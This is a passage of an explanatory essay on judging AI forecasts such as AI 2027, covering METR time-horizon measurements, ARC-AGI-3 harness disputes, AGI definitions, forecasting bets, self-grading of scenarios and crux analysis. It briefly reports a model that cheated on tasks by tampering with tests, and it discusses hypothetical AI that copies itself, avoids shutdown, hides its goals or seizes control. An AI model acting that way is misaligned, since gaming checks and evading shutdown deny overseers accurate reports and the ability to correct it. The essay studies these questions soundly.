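Whether progress speeds up isn't enough to judge if the multiplier has reached 2. AI 2027 notes that the multiplier measures relative speed and that researchers will eventually run into diminishing returns. If new ideas became three times as hard to find while AI doubled the speed of research, progress would slow even though the multiplier had reached 2.

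A company could get closer to an answer by taking AI tools away from randomly chosen research teams for three months, then comparing how much those teams and the others reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because teams without AI could borrow ideas from the others and might be out of practice at working alone. The experiment would also be expensive, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow down some of its own researchers. But a ratio near 1.0, meaning both groups made about the same progress, would be strong evidence against the forecast.

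### What AI companies report instead

The companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but these don't measure how much it speeds the research up. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026. By Amdahl's law, the resulting speedup depends on how much of researchers' time went into writing code, so it needn't be fivefold. If writing code took 30% of their time, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make research only about 1.43 times as fast. The 80% figure is therefore compatible with a multiplier below the one in AI 2027, or above it if AI also helps researchers choose better experiments.

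In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is closer to what AI 2027 is about, because it covers more than coding. But someone has to decide what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't show whether the work Claude leads gets done faster, or whether people would otherwise have done it at all.

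In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work. This describes the system's abilities, but readers can't convert it into a speedup without knowing how much of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks and how much help the system needs. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

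All three figures suggest that AI is doing much more of the work than it did a year or two ago, and it would be strange if that hadn't sped up research at all. But nobody can use them to tell whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.5 or 2 at a given time, or to rank the two companies. Each company also chose its own measure and reported its own results. A forecaster who uses such a figure as a threshold should name the company and the method, and say how the forecast will be judged if the company changes its method.

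### When precise measurements disagree

Even when a threshold has a number, a source and a date, it can still be unclear whether a result meets it. For example, METR (June 2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on its tasks, and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest. Time horizons would take about 18 months to grow that much if they doubled every four months, the rate AI 2027 gives for the period since 2024. A forecaster who predicted a 24-hour time horizon for June 2026 would be right by two of the figures and wrong by the third. METR doesn't treat the June figures as robust, and had said in May that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

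How to count attempts in which a model cheats depends on what the number is for. Someone forecasting a superhuman coder has good reason to count them as failures, because an engineer who tampered with tests to make code pass wouldn't have done the job. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could make it look less capable than it is. Someone worried about AI misbehavior may be more interested in the cheating itself.

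ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, led to a similar dispute over GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, stores its notes and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory.

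The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which makes sense because every model then gets the same help. But customers use a model together with the software around it, called a harness, so the higher score may better reflect what a finished product can do. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. A question asking whether any AI would score 90% by the end of 2026 would have no clear answer unless its rules specified a harness.

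The test is still useful for checking forecasts. In March 2026 the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Anyone who predicted then that no AI would reach 50% that year was wrong with either harness. Similarly, all three of METR's figures are above eight hours. Disagreements over method matter most when the threshold falls between the competing results, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how much those results might differ and choose a threshold that would give the same answer whichever method is used.

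A precise measure may also leave out what people care about. In the exchanges the AI Futures Project collected, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained objected that AI 2027's time horizons use an 80% success rate. He thought this would be "shockingly unreliable" for an AI working entirely by itself, and that something like a cyberattack would need at least 99%. An AI that succeeds at each task 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of completing ten in a row, if failures are independent. He also expected AI to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028 while remaining weaker in fields where only specialist companies have the necessary data. On his view, AI could cross the measured threshold years before it had the ability the forecast depends on.

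### Competing definitions of general AI

People who give different dates for "AGI" are often forecasting different events. Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. In a July 2026 copy of its question list, forecasters gave August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI.

The weakly general system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by talking to it. It must also solve some language puzzles, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learn to play an old Atari game. The general system has to pass a harder Turing test and harder tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car. About 1,800 people answered one question and 1,900 the other, so the four-year gap between the forecast dates probably comes more from the tasks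 than from who answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a definition that is stricter in most ways. To qualify as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median year of 2050 for the institute's panel of experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

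An AI could meet either the institute's definition or Metaculus's harder one without meeting the other. An AI that could do every desk job better than leading professionals but couldn't control a robot would meet the institute's definition but fail Metaculus's model car test. An AI that passed all four Metaculus tests might be worse than a good lawyer at running a trial.

The 18 years between 2032 and 2050 therefore don't measure how much the two groups disagree about the pace of AI. The institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and its experts' median chance of that was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by then, and their median without the condition would be later than 2050. This is approximate because group medians don't multiply exactly. To find out how much of the gap comes from the definitions, someone would have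 to ask the same people both questions.

The two organisations also decide differently whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus relies on a list of tests, which gives a fairly clear result but can go out of date. By the time a system passes, people may no longer think an Atari game has much to do with general intelligence. The institute asks whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. Panellists can use common sense in cases nobody foresaw, but they might apply the definition differently from the forecasters.

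### A bet on the superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project also relied on human judgement when it made a bet with Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur. Basch bet that AI wouldn't reach the project's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The loser pays the winner $100, and Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web company Vercel, will decide who won.

The bet has an event, a deadline, stakes and a judge, but the event is imprecise because AI 2027 defines the superhuman coder in two ways. The first definition requires an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, "while being much faster and cheaper". The second requires one that can do the best coder's job "on tasks involved in AI research", faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. An AI that was 20% faster than the best engineer and cost half as much would arguably meet the second definition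 but not the first, because it wouldn't be "much faster". Rauch might have to choose between the definitions.

Rauch could also lack the evidence to judge correctly. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 but keeps it inside the company, and the public gets a weaker version only in July. If a real company had one in December 2028 and kept it secret, the clairvoyant would award the bet to the AI Futures Project, while Rauch would probably award it to Basch. Letting the judge wait until the middle of 2029 and count any evidence that comes out by then would make this mistake less likely.

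Readers can infer roughly what each side believes from the odds. Someone who stakes $A to win $B breaks even on average if the chance of winning is A ÷ (A + B). With $100 on each side, that chance is 50%, so the bet makes financial sense for the AI Futures Project if a superhuman coder is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2028, and for Basch if it's less likely. The bet doesn't show whether Basch thinks the chance is 45% or 1%, or whether he expects the milestone in 2030 or never.

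Accepting the bet doesn't mean everyone at the AI Futures Project thought the odds were good. Lifland's median when AI 2027 came out was 2030, so he must have put the chance by the end of 2028 at 50% or less. At 40%, for example, the project would lose $20 on average. People may accept a loss of that size for the publicity or to encourage others to bet, so larger stakes would be better evidence of what they believe.

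Uneven odds can reveal more about how confident each side is. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet the project that as of April 2028 AI 2027 will have been less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit risks $800 to win $100, so he should be at least 89% sure to take the bet. The project needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even, yet it complained in its announcement that the bet was "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, that means the writer put the chance that AI 2027 would match the older scenario below 11%.

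## What has grading a detailed scenario shown?

Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo published another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. It came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. People have since graded much of that essay and the early parts of AI 2027.

### What 2026 Looks Like

*AI 2027* credits the essay with anticipating several developments, including AI that reasons step by step, sweeping American limits on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander claims that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat humans at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda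 that didn't materialise.

Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. An outside evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded 35 predictions from the first three years the essay covers.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
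| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The published totals are 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of correct predictions fell each year, as one would expect when a forecast reaches further ahead. But each of the first two years had only nine or ten predictions, so a few different grades could change that pattern. The grades are also one person's judgement. For example, a reader thought Kokotajlo had been completely right that chatbot hype would begin to fade in 2024, but the evaluator had marked him down for it.

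It's hard to tell how good 54% is. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investment firm, makes about ten forecasts for the following year and grades them in the next edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 and counted 33, or 48%, as fully correct. Kokotajlo's share is slightly higher, and he was forecasting up to three years ahead, but a story also contains many safe statements. A fair comparison would require knowing what other well-informed people expected in 2021.

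### How the authors measure pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For predictions with numbers, they estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

They used 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Some came directly from the scenario, such as a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. The scenario doesn't give a full path for time horizons, so they took a typical path from the simulations in their timelines model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

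The valuation of the leading company is an easy one to work out by hand. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. Dividing the story's time by the real time gives

2.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 42%.

Lifland gave the valuation figure as 44% in a comment on Steve Newman's blog, Second Thoughts. The small difference could come from the exact dates. He said valuation and revenue averaged 80%, which puts revenue at about 116%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion forecast.

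| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation of leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 | 44% |
| Annualized revenue of leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 116% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Path from the timelines model | Slightly ahead of that path | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
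| AI R&D progress multiplier | Higher than at publication | About the level the authors had assumed at publication | 17% |
| Computing power | Seven predictions | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The authors then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58–66% depending on the method, and summarised this as roughly 65%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that approach because it would have given nearly half the weight to computing power, and they are much less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much of it there will be.

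That's a sensible reason, but the choice greatly affects the dates. In AI 2027, the takeoff runs from about the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the story's pace, those become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

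Progress can be slower than in the scenario and still be as fast as its authors expected. If a superhuman coder arrives in mid-2030, in line with Lifland's original median, the progress that takes 23 months in the scenario will have taken about 63 months, an average of 37% of the scenario's pace.

### Choices behind the numbers

The grade for valuation depends on when and how someone checks it, because a private company's official valuation jumps when it raises money. OpenAI's was still $500 billion at the end of 2025, so someone who calculated the pace then would have got 28% (two and a half months divided by nine).

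By spring 2026, Lifland thought valuations were about on schedule because private share trading valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly more than $1 trillion, close to AI 2027's figure for April. A reader who preferred official valuations put OpenAI at $852 billion. When they discussed the story's forecast for the end of 2026, Lifland looked again and read the figure as $3 trillion, rather than the $2.5 trillion given in the February grading.

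The coding test had a similar problem. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside evaluation, called the forecast of 85% "remarkably close" because one model scored 82% in late September. It also credited Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, with 80% in August, while the forecasters' own grading gives it 74.5%. The difference probably comes from how much computing power or how many attempts each test allowed. From the forecasters' starting score of 72%, Opus 4.1 had made 19% of the expected gain by their grading and 62% by the outside evaluation.

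Flaws in the benchmark may also have lowered scores. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. An AI that failed every flawed problem and solved all the others would score at most about 84%, just under the forecast.

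The result for time horizons depends on which path counts as AI 2027's forecast. Progress was slightly ahead of the path from the timelines model, but only 66% as fast as the path on the faulty graph that the team had shared widely. If progress matched AI 2027's speed, the time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about three working weeks under the original model and about a year under the newer one.

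The 17% for the AI R&D progress multiplier is easy to misread. Newman took it to mean that AI was speeding up research only 17% as much as forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the multiplier had risen about as fast as expected in 2025, but that he and Lifland now thought it had started lower.

Suppose the story has the multiplier rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and the authors later decide that it really rose from 1.1 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, it gained only 0.05 of the expected 0.2, a pace of 25%, which shows how far reality is behind schedule. But the multiplier actually rose by 0.15, so it's moving at 75% of the expected speed.

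Newman considers the multiplier the most important part of the forecast, and it's also the hardest to grade. The authors made their original estimate before METR published a randomized trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's technical staff, however, reported a median twofold speedup in coding. Lifland called the estimate "more of an educated guess" than the other measures.

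### Grading the rest of the story

The authors graded the remaining sentences for 2025 in words and concluded that most were on pace. They counted the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable as broadly accurate. They also admitted some errors. In the story, for example, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the authors estimated that the leading American companies were really at most two months apart.

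These grades have no scale, and the authors didn't give separate credit for difficulty. They point out that several paragraphs about how companies train AI models were already true at publication, so getting them right isn't evidence of foresight. One reader complained about vague wording, asking what counts as updating a model "frequently". Another thought the authors had been too generous about bioweapons. The authors had called those capabilities "on track" because companies had strengthened their safeguards, but Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out that they were needed.

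The reader who asked about "frequently" also noticed a miss that the authors left out. The story suggests that companies will keep their best models to themselves for months, but in 2025 the public seemed to get them much sooner. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. He probably didn't mean to hide it, but people can easily overlook mistakes when they grade their own work.

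The grades given to a scenario's text can also conflict with its numbers. In the story, OpenBrain has Agent-1 by late 2025, and the authors graded most of the text about it as accurate. But a reader pointed out that a graph from the team put Agent-1's 80% time horizon at one week to one month of work, far beyond any real model at the time. A description such as "great at helping with AI research" can fit systems of very different ability.

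### What happened in 2026

The authors raised their estimate to "more like 75%" in July 2026. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they are averaged.

Part of the increase may come from changes to the list of predictions. The new list omits the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It also has separate grades for the public and internal AI multipliers. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the rise from 65% isn't a clean measurement of AI progress speeding up.

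They thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", had mostly not come true. As far as they could tell, the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a top priority. The story's claim that Chinese models are about six months behind still looked right. But in the story, OpenBrain is by then well protected against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. They doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic was as well protected against its own AI agents.

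The scenario's largest numerical error was about how much the public worries about AI. The survey its authors had chosen showed no increase, though they believed people were paying much more attention. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author said that perhaps they should have left this measure out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. That's a good reason not to use it to predict a date, but the prediction still failed, and a critic can reasonably object to removing it after seeing the result. A commenter trusted the survey more than the authors' impression, because the authors mostly meet people who are interested in AI.

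Some of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 are easier to judge than others. It predicts that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic had passed that level by the end of July. The figure comes from an unnamed source, but if it's right, this prediction came true at least five months early. The time-horizon forecast will be much harder to check, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons as long as three working weeks.

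On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. It is a new forecast prompted by a METR report, not a grading of the old one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the shift towards earlier dates but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Do good early grades support the later chapters?

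AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially more grounded than what follows. The earlier chapters mostly extend existing trends. From 2027 on, the story depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which the authors are much less certain about. A commenter on Newman's blog described the scenario as two stories and argued that the first, in which AI keeps improving normally, doesn't imply the second, in which it suddenly takes over most office work.

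Success in the first part of the scenario supports the second only if people who doubt the second part expected something different from the first. By Bayes' rule, a result with an 80% chance if there will be an intelligence explosion in 2027, and a 60% chance if there won't, raises a 50% belief in the explosion to only 57%. Seven independent results like this would raise it to 88%. But if all seven happen because companies bought as many chips as expected, they count as one result and the belief stays at 57%. This is a reason to be careful about treating AI 2027's seven predictions about computing power as independent evidence.

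Forecasters with very different views of the future can also agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores reveal little about real ability, and it calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize. Lunt, in the rival forecast *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027, and high benchmark scores in 2025 are only weak evidence against that.

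AI 2027's mistakes about 2025 were common. Participants in a separate forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year (the actual score was 81%) and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes for Planned Obsolescence, also found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

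Forecasters differed in how much progress they expected, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Compared with those forecasts, AI 2027's record in 2026 is evidence that its authors understood the speed of progress better than most people.

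Newman argued that the rival views don't diverge much until AI is extremely capable. Lifland replied that useful evidence would appear before then but would need careful interpretation. The best evidence would be a clear measurement of how much AI is speeding up research, because that speedup is where the later chapters depart from ordinary trends. In February the authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

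The pace measure can't settle this either, because it is based on the assumption that events are following the same course as the story. At 75% of the story's pace, the authors expect AI to automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both calculations delay the story's events but keep them in the same order. If AI never speeds up its own development much, revenue and benchmark scores could grow at 75% of the story's pace until the end of 2026 and the intelligence explosion still wouldn't happen.

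The story's claims about the AI's goals are even harder to grade early. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can score a model's alignment the way they can score a coding test. A well-behaved model in 2026 is consistent with both a future in which AI stays safe and one in which later systems hide their goals.

### Metaculus and the Kulveit bet

Metaculus runs a series of forecasting questions based on AI 2027, covering AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, advised on the questions, so they aren't fully independent. But anyone can forecast on them, and Metaculus decides the answers under written rules. This makes the series a better way than self-grading to check whether a particular event happened.

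Until the events happen, the answers are only other people's opinions. Separate questions also can't show whether the story is right about causes. For example, AI might become much better at research and the government might tighten its control of AI companies, but in response to a cyberattack that had nothing to do with AI research.

Kulveit has bet the AI Futures Project that, as of April 2028, AI 2027 will have been less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The bet tests the story as a whole. The judges will be some combination of Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the top three AI systems at that time. None of them wrote either scenario, which is an improvement on authors grading their own work.

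The announcement doesn't specify how the judges should measure accuracy. Without an intelligence explosion by then, AI 2027 would almost certainly lose if the judges give most weight to the main events. It could still do well if they count individual statements, because so many of its details concern 2025 and 2026. The older scenario's claims are less dramatic, so it could win because they were easier to get right.

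Kulveit could win even if an intelligence explosion happened in the summer of 2028, so that result wouldn't show that AI 2027 was badly wrong about where AI is heading. A win for the AI Futures Project would be impressive, but it wouldn't test the extinction forecast, which the race ending places in 2030.

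## How can forecasters find the claims on which they disagree?

Nobody can grade the later chapters of AI 2027 yet, but people who disagree about them can look for cruxes, the claims their disagreement depends on. Many claims sound like cruxes but aren't, so it helps to estimate how much someone's forecast would change if they learned whether the claim was true.

### The arithmetic of a crux

Suppose Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. She thinks there's a 30% chance that researchers will still have no reliable test for hidden goals in AI systems by 2030. If they have no test by then, she would raise her estimate to 24%. If they have one, she would lower it to 4%. These figures fit together, because

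0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%.

If the average came to more than 10%, Ana would be expecting to become more worried, and she should raise her estimate now.

The expected shift is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. Ana has a 30% chance of moving up 14 points and a 70% chance of moving down 6, so her expected shift is

0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points.

Ana also thinks there's a 2% chance that an AI system will seize control of a small country by 2030. A takeover would raise her estimate to 60%, but if none happens, her estimate will fall only to about 9%. The expected shift is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2 percentage points. She can expect to learn about four times as much from the question about the test, even though a takeover would shock her much more than a missing test.

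For any crux with probability p,

expected shift = 2p(1 − p) × the difference between the two possible estimates.

The factor 2p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as someone becomes sure of the answer. So a good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect.

Unlikely events with large effects are still worth watching for. Any government would want to know at once if an AI had seized a country, for example. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls such events "red flags" to distinguish them from cruxes.

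A question can be a crux for two people and still not settle their argument. Suppose Ben and Carla both accept Ana's risk estimates of 24% if researchers have no test and 4% if they have one. Ben thinks there's a 60% chance that researchers will have no test, while Carla thinks there's a 10% chance, so Ben's overall risk estimate is 16% and Carla's is 6%. In 2030 they will both learn whether researchers have a test, and they will then agree on either 24% or 4%.

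Now suppose they both put the chance of having no test at 30%, but disagree about the risk in each case. Ben puts the risk at 50% without a test and 10% with one, which makes his current estimate 22%. Carla puts it at 5% and 1%, so hers is 2.2%.

| What Ben and Carla disagree about | Gap now | Gap if there is no test | Gap if there is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely a test is | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
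| What would follow | 19.8 points | 45 points | 9 points |

When they disagree about what would follow, the average gap after they learn the answer is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 9, which is still 19.8 points. In general, if two people agree on how likely something is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer together, so they need a question to which they would give different probabilities.

### Eight weeks of argument

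The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023. In its forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had enough time to understand the arguments.

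For the new study, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

The groups read background material, argued online and held video calls with moderators. They proposed possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have answers by 2030, and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe under each answer. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

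| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
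| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups moved only slightly closer to agreement, and the debate caused little of that movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining gap.

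These opinions date from spring 2023 and come from people chosen because they disagreed, so they can't show how far apart experts and superforecasters were in general. They're even less useful as a guide to the risk today.

### What the best cruxes could do

Rosenberg and colleagues used "value of information" to measure how much one person would expect to learn from the answer to a question, and "value of discrimination" to measure how much the answer would narrow or widen the disagreement between two people.

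One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk, but a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such system.

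Even so, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Answering one of the best available questions about the next seven years would therefore remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

Individuals could expect to learn more. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The researchers give an example of a crux this informative for a concerned participant who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. The crux has a 20% chance of being true. If it were true, the participant's estimate would fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%.

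That is an expected shift of 7.5 points, whereas the oracle's answer would shift the estimate by 37.5 points on average. Measured in points, the crux would be a fifth as informative as the oracle. The lower figure of 5–10% therefore depends partly on the scale the researchers chose.

The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best ones were mostly about whether researchers could align AI, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. People often argue about AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many capabilities, but these were weak cruxes, since both groups expected very capable AI this century.

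Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have seen important new evidence. But the question isn't much use to outsiders, because it doesn't tell them which evidence to look for.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. No single event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is better.

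People who disagree widely about a probability may still agree about what to do. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

### Conditional trees

In a separate project, the institute asked experts to build "conditional trees", which link nearer-term events to a distant outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes them as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others.

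The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast this outcome and the study's four most informative indicators. One indicator is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030. Forecasters can also estimate how likely the outcome is if a given indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

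A small tree shows why early indicators reveal so little. Ana's question about hidden goals has an expected shift of 8.4 points, but its answer comes in 2030. Suppose researchers hold a public trial of their best test in 2027, and Ana thinks it's equally likely to pass or fail. If it fails, she would put the chance of having no reliable test in 2030 at 40%, and if it passes, at 20%. Her estimates of the catastrophe risk would then be

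- after a failure, 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 4% = 12%
- after a pass, 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8%.

If the 2027 trial matters only as a clue to what happens in 2030, its expected shift is just 2 points. Each uncertain step between an indicator and the final outcome makes the indicator less informative. Someone who needs to decide in 2028 might still prefer the trial, because a more informative answer in 2030 would come too late.

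### How the earlier forecasts have fared

Some of the near-term forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament already look badly wrong. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred, and that the experts had underestimated progress too.

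This should make people more cautious about the sceptics' judgement of AI progress. It bears less directly on their extinction forecasts, because capabilities progress was a weak crux for them. They already expected powerful AI by 2100, and their forecasts were low mostly because of what they believed would happen afterwards.

The institute's June 2026 survey also suggests that forecasters don't disagree mainly about dates. Its experts and superforecasters gave median years for AGI that were only three years apart, although these experts weren't chosen for being worried about AI. Rosenberg's journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) returns to the problem of persistent disagreement and examines the limits of this kind of structured argument.

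### A forecast without a story

*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known rival to AI 2027, contains no month-by-month scenario. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can and should keep control of it.

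Their main mechanism is a long delay between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this delay into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to use them, and society adapts. In programming, for example, language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps. The last stage might be software tailored to each person.

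A critic can test this mechanism without a full scenario. Suppose a capability takes two years to develop, two to turn into a product, six to spread among users and ten for organisations to adapt to. If AI made development instant, the total would fall from 20 years to 18. A critic could challenge this estimate with evidence that the other stages are much shorter, that they overlap, or that AI speeds them up too.

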